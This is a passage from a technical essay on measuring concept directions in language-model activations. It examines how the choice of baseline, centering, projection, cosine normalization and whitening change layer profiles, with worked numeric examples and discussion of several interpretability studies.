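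The U-shape depends on the choice of baseline. If the vectors were instead deviations from the average over K emotions and had similar lengths, their average cosine would be about −1/(K − 1) at every layer. The reported cosines therefore measure how large the vectors' shared part is relative to the differences between emotions. That shared part could be emotion in general or an accidental difference between the emotional and neutral texts.

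Subtracting the activation on a matched neutral prompt cancels the most shared offset. Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model two prompts that said a marriage had been going either "really good" or "really hard", then described an anniversary party in the same words. On the word that differed, the scores for "happy" differed most in the early layers. On the shared text about the party, they barely differed in the early layers but differed substantially in the late ones. Comparing the two versions at the same token position cancels any offset they share at each layer. Norm growth could still exaggerate the late difference on the shared text, but it would work against the early difference on the changed word, so the early result is more convincing without a correction for norm.

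Matching can also reduce scatter, which the other baselines can't do. If the scores of the two prompts have standard deviation σ and correlation ρ, their difference has variance

2σ²(1 − ρ)

The variance of the difference is smaller than the variance of a single score only if the correlation ρ between the two scores is above 0.5. A neutral prompt that shares little with the concept prompt makes the result noisier. With no correlation, the standard deviation at the example's late layer would rise from 12.6 to 17.9.

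### Baselines that contain the concept

If a fraction f of the baseline texts carry the concept, the baseline includes that fraction of the concept's shift. A concept text then keeps only 1 − f of its centered score, and a neutral text scores below zero. With f = 0.5, the example's late scores become 2 and −2, and the early ones 0.4 and −0.4. The gap between the texts and its fivefold increase with depth don't change. But if every baseline text carries the concept, concept texts score zero on average at every layer, however strongly the model represents the concept.

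With many related concepts, including the concept in its own baseline does little harm. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, subtract the average of the other seven emotions from each of their eight, while Sofroniew and colleagues subtract the average over all 171. For K concepts, the two versions differ only by a factor:

mₑ − (average over all K) = (K − 1)/K × (mₑ − average over the others)

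Including an emotion in its own baseline average multiplies its difference from the mean of the other emotions by (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of emotions. This factor is 0.875 for eight emotions and 0.994 for 171. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) averages over all six of its emotions, so its factor is 0.83. The factor is the same at every layer, so it doesn't affect the shape of a profile across layers. Near-synonyms matter more, since a list with "afraid", "scared", "frightened" and "terrified" puts four versions of nearly the same concept into the baseline.

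A concept that is present in every text under study is harder to deal with. Sofroniew and colleagues measured scores on the colon after the word "Assistant", just before the model's reply. The "loving" vector was active for all 12 of their test prompts, which ranged from a child's first steps to a break-in. They consider this consistent with the assistant tending to respond with empathy.

A mean offset at that colon would produce the same pattern. Subtracting the average activation at the colon over many prompts would remove the offset, but it would also remove any real tendency toward warmth that the model has in every reply. Both add the same constant to the score, so no choice of baseline can separate them. Separating them requires other evidence, such as how adding or removing the vector changes the replies.

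### Baselines that contain the first token

A baseline averaged over all tokens includes the massive activations at the first token. In the earlier calculation for 100-token texts in Llama 2 7B, these activations shifted the average score on a random unit vector by about 0.46 until the model canceled them at layer 31. Subtracting a baseline averaged over such texts shifts every ordinary token's score by the same amount in the opposite direction, which is more than the score's typical size of 0.3. Centering therefore adds a step to the profiles of ordinary tokens that was previously present only in profiles that included the first token. Leaving the first token and the first period or newline out of the baseline prevents this.

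The emotion vectors of Sofroniew and colleagues avoid most of the problem because the averages start at the 50th token, which they chose for a different reason. An average could still include a first period or newline that comes after the 50th token, but most one-paragraph stories will have a period well before then.

### Projecting out the top components

The last step in the construction of the emotion vectors removes whole directions. Here it makes no difference whether one changes the vector or the activation. With P = I − UUᵀ, which is a symmetric matrix,

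(Pv)·h = v·(Ph)

so projecting the components out of the vector gives the same dot product as projecting them out of every activation. (For cosines, the two versions differ because they leave activations with different lengths.)

Projecting out the principal components of neutral-text activations removes the mean offset μ only if μ lies in the span of those components. Principal component analysis normally subtracts the mean first, so the components describe how neutral texts differ from one another, and μ can point in a different direction. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) averages the activations for each emotion and then projects out components computed from 40 neutral stories. Whether its vectors still contain the shared mean depends on whether the neutral data were centered before the analysis.

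At the late layer of the three-coordinate example, the top component is the third coordinate, which has 89 percent of the variance and contains all of μ. Projecting it out turns the concept vector from (0.8, 0, 0.6) into (0.8, 0, 0). The mean scores are 4 with the concept and 0 without it, the same as after centering. But the standard deviation of the scores falls from 12.6 to 4, so a randomly chosen text with the concept outscores a randomly chosen neutral text 76 percent of the time instead of 59 percent.

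Khan and colleagues found a much larger improvement in two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. They measured how often a text with a given emotion outscores one without it, where 50 percent is chance. Averaged over all layers and eight emotions, this rate rose from 62 to 88 percent in the smaller model and from 61 to 89 percent in the larger one. At the layer they chose for further analysis in each model, a single component accounted for more than 99 percent of the variance among neutral texts, so they removed only that one.

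Khan and colleagues don't explain why this component is so extreme, but the first token could be the cause. They average over all tokens in each text except special and padding tokens. Qwen2.5 doesn't put a special token at the start of plain text, so the average includes the first token. If that token has a massive activation, as it does in the middle layers of the 7-billion-parameter version, it contributes more to the average in shorter texts. The component would then mostly measure text length. Recomputing the averages without the first token would test this.

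The replication in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) fits this explanation. It follows the procedure of Sofroniew and colleagues in Gemma 2 27B, including the start at the 50th token, and the projection changes little. The projection removes 18 percent of the variance of the emotion vectors. At layer 31 of 46, the correlation between their first principal component and human ratings of each emotion's pleasantness rises from 0.68 to 0.72. The correlation between the second component and ratings of arousal (how intense or activated an emotion is) rises from 0.62 to 0.67. The model and the measure differ from those of Khan and colleagues, so the comparison is only suggestive.

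### When the removed components carry the concept

Projection deletes everything along the removed directions, including any part of the concept that lies there. If the concept in the example's late layer shifted the third coordinate instead of the first by 5, the raw scores would be 33 with the concept and 30 without it, but both would be 0 after projection.

Mu and Viswanath found that the top components of word vectors largely encode word frequency. *Unsupervised Post-processing of Word Vectors via Conceptor Negation* (2018) justifies removing them on the grounds that frequency is arguably unrelated to meaning. That is reasonable for judging word similarity, but technical or formal language uses rarer words, so removing these components could take away much of what defines a vector for "technical".

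Taking the components from neutral text reduces this risk if the text is neutral with respect to the concept being scored. Emotionally neutral transcripts can still vary a lot in formality, so they are a reasonable source of components for an emotion vector but a bad one for a formality vector. Mu and Viswanath raise a related concern about an earlier method that removes the top direction of the dataset under study. In a collection of news headlines, for example, that direction may encode what news articles have in common.

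Khan and colleagues found that cleaner vectors don't always make better features. They trained classifiers to predict positive or negative sentiment from a text's eight emotion scores. Accuracy was 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points lower with the cleaned vectors than with the raw ones, in both models and on both datasets. A classifier with eight scores can learn weights that cancel a disturbance common to all of them, so the projection adds little and can remove useful information.

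Steering gave the opposite result. The researchers combined the emotion vectors into one direction from negative to positive emotions, scaled it to length 1 and added it to the activations. The cleaned version always moved the model's sentiment judgments more than the strongest of 50 random directions, while the raw version always moved them less. Most of the raw vector's length presumably lay along the component that the projection removed.

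A fixed variance threshold also complicates layer profiles because it can remove a different number of components at each layer. At the example's late layer, one component accounts for at least 50 percent of the variance. At the early layer, all three coordinates vary equally, so reaching 50 percent means removing two of the three directions, chosen by chance. On average, this removes two-thirds of the concept vector's squared length. In a real model, the number of removed components could fall abruptly where massive activations appear, if the neutral averages include the first token.

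The effect of the projection also varied with depth in Gemma 2. Hollowell repeated the analysis on the token embeddings, before any layer has run. The projection raised their correlation with pleasantness from 0.38 to 0.48 but lowered their correlation with arousal from 0.28 to 0.18, whereas at layer 31 it raised both. The correlation with arousal therefore appears to grow more between the embeddings and layer 31 with the projection (0.18 to 0.67) than without it (0.28 to 0.62).

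Hollowell concludes from the cleaned values that the network has to build its own representation of arousal. The raw values support a weaker version of that claim, although with only 45 rated emotions, a difference of 0.1 between two such correlations could be due to chance. One can measure how much of a rise depends on the projection by computing the profile with and without it and checking what share of the concept vector it removes at each layer.

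## Cosine similarity and other ways of removing length

Centering removes the offset from a concept score but not the effect of norm growth. Researchers usually correct for norm growth by "normalizing", which can mean three different operations.

| Operation | What it divides by | Can it change which of two texts at a layer scores higher? |
|---|---|---|
| Unit concept vector | The length of the concept vector | No |
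| Cosine similarity | The length of the concept vector and the length of the text's own activation | Yes |
| Layer scaling | The average activation length at that layer | No |

Normalizing the concept vector to unit length and layer scaling both divide all scores at a layer by the same number, so they change only the layer profile. Cosine similarity divides by a different number for each text, so it also changes comparisons between texts at the same layer.

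### Scaling the concept vector to length 1

Scaling the concept vector to length 1 at every layer removes the vector's growth from the score but leaves the growth of the activations. In the three-coordinate example, if the concept vector had natural lengths of 1 and 5 at the two layers, the concept text's centered scores would be 0.8 and 20. With unit vectors they are 0.8 and 4.

Rescaling also makes a badly estimated vector look like a good one. If a researcher estimates the vector from 20 texts with the concept and 20 without it, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/20) in a coordinate with standard deviation σ. For the third coordinate, this is 0.16 at the early layer and 6.3 at the late one, where the concept shifts the first coordinate by only 5. In roughly four out of ten such samples, the late vector would point more toward the third coordinate than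 toward the concept, but rescaling would still give it length 1.

A feature vector's length sometimes cancels out of a score even without normalization. Shafran and colleagues measure how well a feature detects a concept by taking its highest cosine with any token in each sentence. They average these values over sentences with the concept and over neutral sentences, then take the logarithm of the ratio. They chose cosines over projections to make methods with different scales comparable. But with projections, doubling a feature vector's length would double both averages and leave the ratio unchanged. The cosine matters here because it also divides by each activation's length. Without that division, one very long activation in each sentence could supply the highest value.

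### Three results from the same activations

The example's concept vector already has length 1, so only the other two operations change the scores. The table shows the concept text's score after each of those two.

| Score | Early layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|
| Centered, no length correction | 0.8 | 4 |
| Cosine of the raw activation | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| Cosine of the centered activation | 0.8 | 0.8 |
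| Centered, divided by the layer's root-mean-square length | 0.60 | 0.074 |

Depending on the correction, the concept gets stronger with depth, stays the same or nearly vanishes.

The raw cosines, 0.99 and 0.68, mostly reflect the layer's average activation μ. The neutral text's activation is μ, and its cosine is 0.6 at both layers. At the late layer, μ has length 50 and the concept adds only 5, so the concept text's activation points almost exactly along μ and its cosine is close to 0.6. The longer μ is relative to what each text adds to it, the closer every text's cosine gets to 0.6.

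Even the early cosine of 0.99 is misleading. The concept's shift alone, (1, 0, 0), has a cosine of 0.8 with the concept vector. Adding the mean turns the activation toward the third coordinate, where the concept vector's error also lies, so the match appears almost perfect.

With centering, the activations become (1, 0, 0) and (5, 0, 0), which point in the same direction, so both cosines are 0.8. This value measures what share of the text's departure from the average lies along the concept vector, not how large the departure is. A text with a tenth as much of the concept would also have a centered cosine of 0.8. The neutral text's centered cosine is undefined because its centered activation has length zero.

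The value of 0.8 also applies only to texts whose activations equal the concept's average. Individual texts scatter around that average, which makes their centered activations longer without raising the average score. If the scatter is normal with the example's standard deviations, the centered cosines of individual concept texts average about 0.62 at the early layer and 0.25 at the late one. Averaging the activations before taking the cosine therefore gives a different result from averaging the cosines of individual texts.

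Layer scaling divides by the root-mean-square length of all activations at a layer, which keeps the size of the departure. This length is √(|μ|² + V), where μ is the mean activation and V is the total variance. It is √1.75 ≈ 1.32 at the early layer and √2,950 ≈ 54.3 at the late one. The concept's contribution grows fivefold while this length grows 41-fold, so the scaled score falls by a factor of about eight.

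Most of the late layer's length comes from the mean, and centering removes the mean from the score but not from the divisor. Dividing by the full length is appropriate for estimating what the next block receives, since the block normalizes the whole activation, including the mean. To compare the concept with the differences between texts, one can instead divide by the root-mean-square distance from the mean. That distance is 0.87 at the early layer and 21.2 at the late one, which gives scores of 0.92 and 0.19.

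### Why centering has to come first

Subtracting the neutral text's cosine from the concept text's cosine is not the same as centering the activations first. It gives 0.39 and 0.08 instead of 0.8 and 0.8. The reason is visible when the cosine is split into two terms:

cos(v, h) = v·μ / |h| + v·(h − μ) / |h|

For a concept vector v of length 1, the cosine with a hidden state h is v·μ/|h| + v·(h − μ)/|h|, where μ is the mean hidden state. The offset v·μ is the same for every text, but dividing it by |h| makes it vary between texts. At the early layer, it contributes 0.6 to the neutral text's cosine and 0.6/1.41 ≈ 0.42 to the concept text's, so subtracting 0.6 from the concept text's cosine removes too much. The second term is also too small, because |h| includes the length of the mean, and no later subtraction can correct this.

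A detector of harmful prompts shows how an uncentered angle can mislead. In *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) argues for using angles because activations lengthen with depth. The method computes the first principal component c of the activations from 200 harmless prompts, then measures the angle between c and each new prompt's activation. At layer 20 of Qwen3.5-0.8B, harmful prompts had a larger average angle than harmless ones (1.80 versus 1.17 radians). In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the order was reversed (1.34 versus 1.82). Llorente-Saguer interprets this as a difference between the two model families.

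The reversal may mean nothing, because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary. −c describes the data as well as c does, and using it instead turns an angle θ into π − θ. In Qwen3.5-0.8B this would change 1.80 and 1.17 to 1.34 and 1.97, which is close to the result for Qwen2.5-0.5B.

The average angles for harmless prompts also include an offset from the mean activation. After centering, these prompts would average zero along c, which corresponds to an angle of about π/2 ≈ 1.57. Their actual averages of 1.17 and 1.82 therefore depend largely on the direction of the mean activation relative to c, so we can learn little from the average angles about how either model represents harm. The detector still works well because it flags unusual angles in either direction. Across six model variants, it gave a harmful prompt a higher anomaly score than a harmless one about 94 to 96 percent of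 the time.

### A falling cosine with nothing removed

Suppose an early layer writes a component of length 5 along the concept vector, and no later layer changes it. The rest of the activation is orthogonal to the vector and grows from length 20 to length 200. The cosine falls from

5 / √(5² + 20²) ≈ 0.24

to

5 / √(5² + 200²) ≈ 0.025.

The concept's component still has its original length, although on a plot of the normalized score it looks as if the model had erased the concept. Without normalization, the projection would be 5 at both layers.

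Centering doesn't solve this problem if the growth is specific to each text, because subtracting the layer's average leaves that growth in place. Layer scaling doesn't solve it either, because the average length it divides by grows too. The only way to tell whether the concept has been removed or the rest of the activation has grown is to compare the projections onto the same concept vector at both layers, before dividing them by anything.

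### Thinking about aquariums

This distinction matters for an experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, on whether Claude models can control their internal states. The prompt asked a model to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", and a second version told it not to think about the word. At each token of the written sentence, Lindsey measured the cosine between the activation and the word's concept vector, which is the activation for a prompt about the word minus the average activation for prompts about 100 other words.

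As a baseline, he also measured cosines with the vectors for other words unrelated to the prompt. If writing any sentence produced a high cosine with this type of vector, those cosines would be high too.

In every model, the cosine for the word was above this baseline when the model was told to think about the word, and higher than when it was told not to. The gap between the two conditions usually appeared in the second half of the model and narrowed toward the end. By the last layer, the cosine had fallen back to the baseline in Claude Opus 4.1 but was still above it in the older Claude 3 models. Lindsey describes the word as a kind of "motor impulse" in the older models and as "silent" in Opus 4.1.

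He suggests that more capable models may be more confident about the next token, and that the next token's representation "drowns out the representation of other 'thoughts' in later layers". This is almost the same as the fixed-component example, since the aquarium component could keep its full length while the part that encodes the next token grows.

The baseline of unrelated words doesn't rule this out. When an activation gets longer, the cosine with a fixed component shrinks, but the typical cosine with a random vector stays the same (1/64 ≈ 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions). In the fixed-component example, the early cosine of 0.24 is 15 times this level, while the late one of 0.025 is only 1.6 times as large and would be hard to distinguish from the baseline. (Vectors for real words overlap more than random ones, so the actual baseline is probably wider.)

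Comparing the "think" and "don't think" prompts has the same limitation. Any shared offset largely cancels because both conditions use the same sentences and vectors, but a longer activation also shrinks the gap between the conditions.

The cosine supports one of Lindsey's conclusions, that the word has almost no effect on what Opus 4.1 writes. The final normalization divides the activation by its length before the model predicts the next token. If a component's share of that length falls tenfold, its contribution to the scores of candidate tokens also falls tenfold, apart from the effect of the learned gains. This is true whether the component shrank or the rest of the activation grew. Supporting the stronger claim, that the model suppresses the word before the last layer, would require projections that haven't been divided by the activation's length.

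The concept vectors may also represent something different at the last layer. Lindsey recorded them just before the model starts a reply about the word, when the last layer's activation should mostly encode the reply's first token. The model isn't about to produce that token while it writes an unrelated sentence, so the cosine could fall even if some other direction still represented the word.

Sudden drops at the end could also be common because the last layer tends to turn the activation more than the middle layers do. *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining* (2026) found this in all the architectures it tested, using cosines between each layer's input and output on 100 text samples. If a layer adds a vector that is orthogonal to both the activation and the concept vector, the concept's cosine is multiplied by the cosine of the angle turned. A 60-degree turn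 would therefore halve the concept's cosine, even though the activation's component along the concept vector stays the same.

### Evidence that direction carries the concept

Dividing an activation by its length is safe only if the length carries no information about the concept. Aparin and Gaintseva tested this most directly, using probes on 28 combinations of model and dataset. Accuracy on unit-length activations was always within 0.9 percentage points of accuracy on raw activations. Probes that saw only the length scored between 45.2 and 57.9 percent, where guessing would give about 50. For sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, accuracy was 92.5 percent with raw activations, 92.4 with unit-length ones and 53.4 with length alone.

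The match between raw and unit-length probes is unsurprising for the Llama and Qwen models, because dividing by nearly constant lengths changes little besides the overall scale. At three-quarters of the models' depth, the standard deviation of lengths at the last prompt token was only about 6 to 9 percent of the average.

Gemma 2 9B is a better test because the standard deviation there was 53 percent of the average. The accuracies of its raw and unit-length probes still differed by at most 0.9 points, although both probes were less accurate (58 to 75 percent) than those in most of the other models.

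These probes show that, within one layer, the cosine loses little information about truthfulness, toxicity or sentiment. They don't compare layers, so they don't show that equal cosines at two layers mean equal amounts of the concept. Length could also matter for other concepts, such as how common a word is.

In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) tested normalization on whole layer profiles. They computed a separate harm vector at every layer by adjusting the difference of means for the spread within each class. They then scored the last token of each prompt against these vectors and reduced the profile of scores to seven numbers, including its final value, its total rise and the layer where it first exceeds a threshold. A very small neural network used these numbers to classify the prompt as harmful or harmless.

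They repeated this with and without normalization. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of harmful prompts the classifier catches with the share of the prompts it flags that are in fact harmful.

| Normalization | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5 | 84.0 | 87.5 |
| Concept vector only | 85.1 | 84.8 | 88.0 |
| Concept vector and activation | 86.3 | 86.3 | 89.3 |

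Normalizing both vectors improves the scores by 1.8 to 2.3 points. (The paper's text gives 1.3 to 1.8, which doesn't match its results table.) About two-thirds of the gain comes from dividing by the activation's length, so normalizing only the concept vector is not a substitute for cosine similarity.

The gain may be small because norm growth affects harmful and harmless prompts alike, and a classifier can learn to correct for it. F1 is also a weak test of whether a profile tracks harm, since the classifier still reached an F1 of 77 to 80 when Mohammad and Bayazıt replaced the harm vectors with random ones. The results are good evidence that cosine profiles are more useful for sorting prompts, but much weaker evidence that a rise in such a profile shows harm emerging at the layers where it rises.

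These cosines are also uncentered. In Llama 3.1 8B, harmless prompts had average scores near zero while harmful ones rose to 0.4 or more in the late layers, so the offset from not centering seems small here. It may be larger for other vectors.

### When length should stay in the score

The length of an activation reflects everything the model represents at that token, but the length of a difference between two activations can be much more specific. Vo and colleagues expect each fine-tuned model's displacement from the base model both to shrink and to turn away from the teachers' direction as the owl preference fades. They keep the displacement's length because cosine similarity would measure only the change in direction.

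Suppose a teacher's displacement is 100 units along the owl vector and a student's is 58 units in the same direction. Both have a cosine of 1 with the owl vector, so cosine similarity would show no loss, even though the projection falls from 100 to 58. Dividing both projections by the layer's average activation length would correct for norm growth between layers while preserving the difference between the models.

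The same reasoning applies to centered activations, which are displacements from the layer's average. Layer scaling is therefore suited to measuring how strongly a text expresses a concept, and the centered cosine to identifying in what way the text differs from that average.

Length can also affect a model's behavior even if it doesn't encode the concept. Aparin and Gaintseva rotated activations toward a concept vector until their cosine with it was 0.7, then varied only their length. At the original length, the model's perplexity was about 152 times its normal value. Making the activations 20 percent longer reduced this to 84 times, and the effect on the target behavior changed by only 1.4 percentage points. This may be because the outputs of later layers are smaller relative to a longer activation and so change it less.

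### Massive activations and outlier dimensions in the divisor

If an extreme coordinate holds a share p of an activation's squared length, the cosine with every concept vector that has no weight on that coordinate shrinks by a factor of

√(1 − p).

If p rises from 0.5 at one layer to 0.99 at a later one, the factor falls from 0.71 to 0.10. One unrelated coordinate would then make a concept profile drop sevenfold.

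Massive activations reduce cosine similarity at the tokens that carry them. In Llama 2 7B, a concept component of length 5 gives a cosine of about 0.25 at an ordinary token, where the rest of the activation has length 19. At the first token, where the activation has length 2,970, the cosine is 0.0017. Subtracting the average first-token activation raises the cosine only to 0.03, because the remaining variation between texts has a typical length of about 164.

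The cosine has an advantage over the raw score when averaging over all tokens. No cosine can exceed 1, so the first token of a 100-token text can shift the average by at most 0.01. With raw scores, the same token could outweigh all the others combined.

The first token's direction can still affect the profiles of other tokens. *OrthoRank* (2025) compared normalized activations across the layers of Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B. Once the first token became an attention sink, its direction hardly changed from layer to layer, while the directions of the other tokens gradually moved closer to it. If a concept vector overlaps with this direction, its raw cosine with ordinary tokens would therefore rise across layers in any text. Centering at each layer removes the part of this drift that all texts share.

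Extreme values also distort layer scaling, and how much depends on the type of average. In the earlier 100-token text from Llama 2 7B, the median length is 19, the mean is 49 and the root mean square is about 298. Dividing by the root mean square would make ordinary tokens' scores about 16 times smaller than dividing by the median would. The three-coordinate example could use the root mean square only because it has no massive activations.

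Measurements by Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that this problem is at least as serious in newer models. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the standard deviation of activation lengths was 7 percent of the mean at the last prompt token, 11 percent over generated tokens, and 479 percent over all prompt tokens. At 479 percent, the root-mean-square length is about 4.9 times the mean. A divisor should therefore be computed from the same kind of token as the scores.

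### Scoring after the model's own normalization

Each block already removes length from its input, so a researcher could score the normalized copy instead of the residual stream. For RMSNorm, leaving out the tiny constant ε, the score of the normalized copy is

v·RMSNorm(h) = √d × (g ⊙ v)·h / |h|

where d is the number of coordinates and g is the vector of learned gains. If all gains are 1 and v has length 1, this is the raw cosine times √d. In the three-coordinate example, the concept text's score would be 1.71 at the early layer and 1.17 at the late one, which are the raw cosines of 0.99 and 0.68 times √3. The offset is still present, so the normalized copies need centering too.

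Trained gains are not all 1, and they differ between layers. *LayerRoPE* (2026) examined 16 pretrained models and found that the gain vectors grow longer and rotate with depth, with about 99 percent of coordinates following the same trajectory. Scoring after normalization therefore removes the effect of growing activations but adds the effect of growing gains. If the example's gains were 1 at the early layer and 3 at the late one, the concept text's score would rise from 1.71 to 3.5, even though its cosine falls.

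The gains can also change the activation's direction. Suppose the late layer's gains are 1 for the first two coordinates and 0.1 for the third, so that the outlier dimension has much less effect on the block. The late score then drops from 1.17 to 0.24, and more than half of it comes from the concept, compared with 12 percent before. Measuring the residual stream alone would not show how clearly the concept is present in the block's input. Most models also have separate gains for the attention block and the perceptron in each layer, so the same residual stream can produce two different profiles.

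Scores computed after normalization are better for studying what a particular block receives, if the researcher includes the learned gains and computes the concept vector from the same normalized activations. But their scale is no more uniform across layers than that of scores from the residual stream. Dividing centered scores by the median activation length at least keeps the learned gains out of the comparison between layers.

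## Standardization and whitening

A single highly variable coordinate can obscure a concept's effect on its score, even after centering and length correction. At the late layer of the three-coordinate example, the concept raises the score by 4, but the scores of individual texts have a standard deviation of 12.6, nearly all of it from the third coordinate. Three corrections use measurements of this scatter. Score standardization divides the centered score by its standard deviation. Coordinate standardization divides each coordinate of the activation by that coordinate's standard deviation. Whitening gives the coordinates equal variance and also removes the correlations between them.

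| Correction | What it has to estimate, for d coordinates | Early layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centering only | The average activation | 0.8 | 4 |
| Score standardization | Also one standard deviation | 1.6 | 0.32 |
| Coordinate standardization | Also d standard deviations | 1.6 | 0.98 |
| Whitening | Also d(d + 1)/2 variances and covariances | 1.6 | 0.98 |

Coordinate standardization and whitening both rescale the concept vector in the same way as the activations, and the vector is then normalized to length 1. The two methods give the same scores here because the example's coordinates are uncorrelated.

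### Dividing the score by its spread

The covariance matrix Σ of a layer has the variance of each coordinate on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of coordinates everywhere else. The variance of the score v·h is vᵀΣv, so the standardized score is

v·(h − μ) / √(vᵀΣv)

You can do this without Σ by scoring a large sample of neutral texts and taking the standard deviation of their scores. In the example, this standard deviation is √(0.64 × 0.25 + 0.36 × 0.25) = 0.5 at the early layer and √(0.64 × 25 + 0.36 × 400) ≈ 12.6 at the late one. The concept text therefore scores 1.6 standard deviations above the average neutral text at the early layer and 0.32 at the late one.

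Norm growth cancels. If all activations and the concept vector become g times longer, the numerator and the denominator both grow by g².

But like layer scaling, score standardization can't change which of two texts scores higher. At the late layer, a random concept text still outscores a random neutral one only 59 percent of the time. The low score of 0.32 shows that the third coordinate makes concept and neutral texts harder to tell apart, but standardization doesn't correct this.

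Rescaling similarity scores has the same limitation. In *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations*, He, Garcia and colleagues (2024) studied whether models capture the meaning of noun compounds such as "eager beaver". They rescaled the similarity between a compound and its synonym, using the compound's similarity to random items as the new lower bound. They acknowledge that this doesn't directly address outlier dimensions, which distort the similarities before the rescaling.

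The texts used to compute the standard deviation should not contain the concept. If half of them did, the variance would include a quarter of the squared gap between the mean scores of the two kinds of text. The measured gap would then be 1.25 standard deviations instead of 1.6 at the early layer, and 0.31 instead of 0.32 at the late one. The error is largest where the concept is strongest, so it makes the layers look more alike than they are.

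### Why the late score recovers

Coordinate standardization replaces each coordinate hᵢ by

zᵢ = (hᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

At the late layer, standardization turns the concept's shift of (5, 0, 0) into (1, 0, 0). The concept vector is a difference between activations, so its coordinates are divided by the same values. It becomes (0.8/5, 0, 0.6/20) = (0.16, 0, 0.03), or about (0.98, 0, 0.18) when rescaled to length 1, and the score is 0.98.

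The late score recovers because the division shrinks the vector's error much more than its correct part. The unwanted third coordinate falls from 75 percent to 19 percent of the size of the first. At the early layer all three standard deviations are equal, so the vector keeps its direction and the score is 1.6, as with score standardization.

Standardization does change which texts score higher. At the late layer, a random concept text now outscores a random neutral one 76 percent of the time. Projecting out the third coordinate gave the same figure, but standardization keeps that coordinate with a small weight instead of deleting it.

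The remaining fall from 1.6 to 0.98 mostly reflects a real drop in how detectable the concept is. A perfect concept vector would use only the first coordinate, where the concept shifts a text by 1/0.5 = 2 standard deviations at the early layer and 5/5 = 1 at the late one. The score is this best possible separation times the cosine between the vector and the concept's shift, both in rescaled coordinates, which gives 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 at the early layer and 1 × 0.98 = 0.98 at the late one. The profile slightly understates how much harder the concept becomes to detect, because rescaling reduces the effect of the vector's error more at the late layer.

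### Correlated coordinates

If two coordinates each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8, and the concept shifts the first by 1 and leaves the second unchanged, then the two classes of text lie 1 standard deviation apart along the first coordinate. Standardization changes nothing here because both variances are already 1.

The second coordinate carries no information about the concept, but it predicts much of the noise in the first. Consider the score h₁ − 0.8h₂. The concept still raises it by 1, while its variance is only

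1 + 0.8² − 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36

The standard deviation is therefore 0.6, and the classes lie 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67 standard deviations apart. A concept text outscores a neutral one 88 percent of the time instead of 76 percent.

Whitening finds this combination without anyone having to look for it. It replaces the activation by

z = Σ^(−1/2)(h − μ)

where Σ^(−1/2) is the symmetric matrix whose square is the inverse of Σ. After this change of coordinates, every direction has variance 1, so the length of the whitened class difference is the separation in standard deviations. For a class difference v that length is √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v), which is √(1/0.36) ≈ 1.67 here.

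Coordinate standardization also depends on which axes the model uses. In the model that Elhage, Lasenby and Olah trained with a random rotation, no coordinate of the stream looked extreme. If you rotate the first and third coordinates of the example's late layer by 45 degrees, both have a variance of 212.5 and their correlation is 0.88 in magnitude. Standardization then scales both by the same amount, and the concept text stays 0.32 standard deviations above the neutral one. Whitening still gives 0.98. Coordinate standardization works in most trained models because their extreme values sit in a few coordinates.

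### The link to discriminant analysis

The dot product of a whitened concept vector and a whitened activation is

(Σ^(−1/2)v)·(Σ^(−1/2)(h − μ)) = vᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)

This is the score that linear discriminant analysis uses, a method that the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1936 for telling two groups apart. Suppose that concept texts and neutral texts have normally distributed activations with averages μ₊ and μ₋ and the same covariance Σ. The logarithm of how much more probable an activation h is under the first distribution than under the second is

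½(h − μ₋)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ₋) − ½(h − μ₊)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ₊)

The terms that are quadratic in h cancel, leaving

(μ₊ − μ₋)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − (μ₊ + μ₋)/2)

With v = μ₊ − μ₋, this equals the whitened score except for a baseline at the midpoint of the two means, which shifts all scores by the same amount. Under these assumptions, no score of any kind separates the two classes better. This guarantee holds only if v is the true difference between the means, and an estimated concept vector only approximates that difference.

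Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used this score to separate true from false statements, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", in Llama 2 models. They were concerned about a second feature that varies independently of truth but whose direction isn't orthogonal to the truth direction. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ makes the score less sensitive to such a feature. They subtracted each class's average from its statements before computing Σ, so the gap between true and false statements didn't inflate the variance. They used Σ⁻¹ only when the test and training statements came from the same dataset, and the plain difference of means otherwise.

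The direction that best separates two classes may not be the one the model uses. Given unlimited data and equal covariances, logistic regression finds the same direction as Σ⁻¹v. Marks and Tegmark added such directions to the activations of false statements and subtracted them from those of true statements, to test whether the model's true/false labels would change. They measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the model labels a false statement true as confidently as it does a true one.

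When directions were learned from statements about cities and tested on Spanish translations, logistic regression scored 0.13 on false statements in the 13-billion-parameter model, while the difference of means scored 0.77. In the 70-billion-parameter model, they scored 0.55 and 0.58. Across all training sets, both models and both kinds of change, the difference of means had the larger effect in 17 of 20 comparisons. Logistic regression on a finite dataset only approximates Σ⁻¹v, so these results don't test whitening directly, but they are a good reason to use Σ⁻¹v for scoring and v for steering.

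### Concept vectors and probe weights

A concept vector and the weights of a linear probe are both lists of d numbers, but a change of coordinates affects them in opposite ways (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026, *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*). If every activation h becomes Ah + t, a concept vector v computed as a difference between activations becomes Av. To give each text the same score as before, up to a constant that the probe's bias can absorb, the probe weights w must become A⁻ᵀw, where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of the transpose of A.

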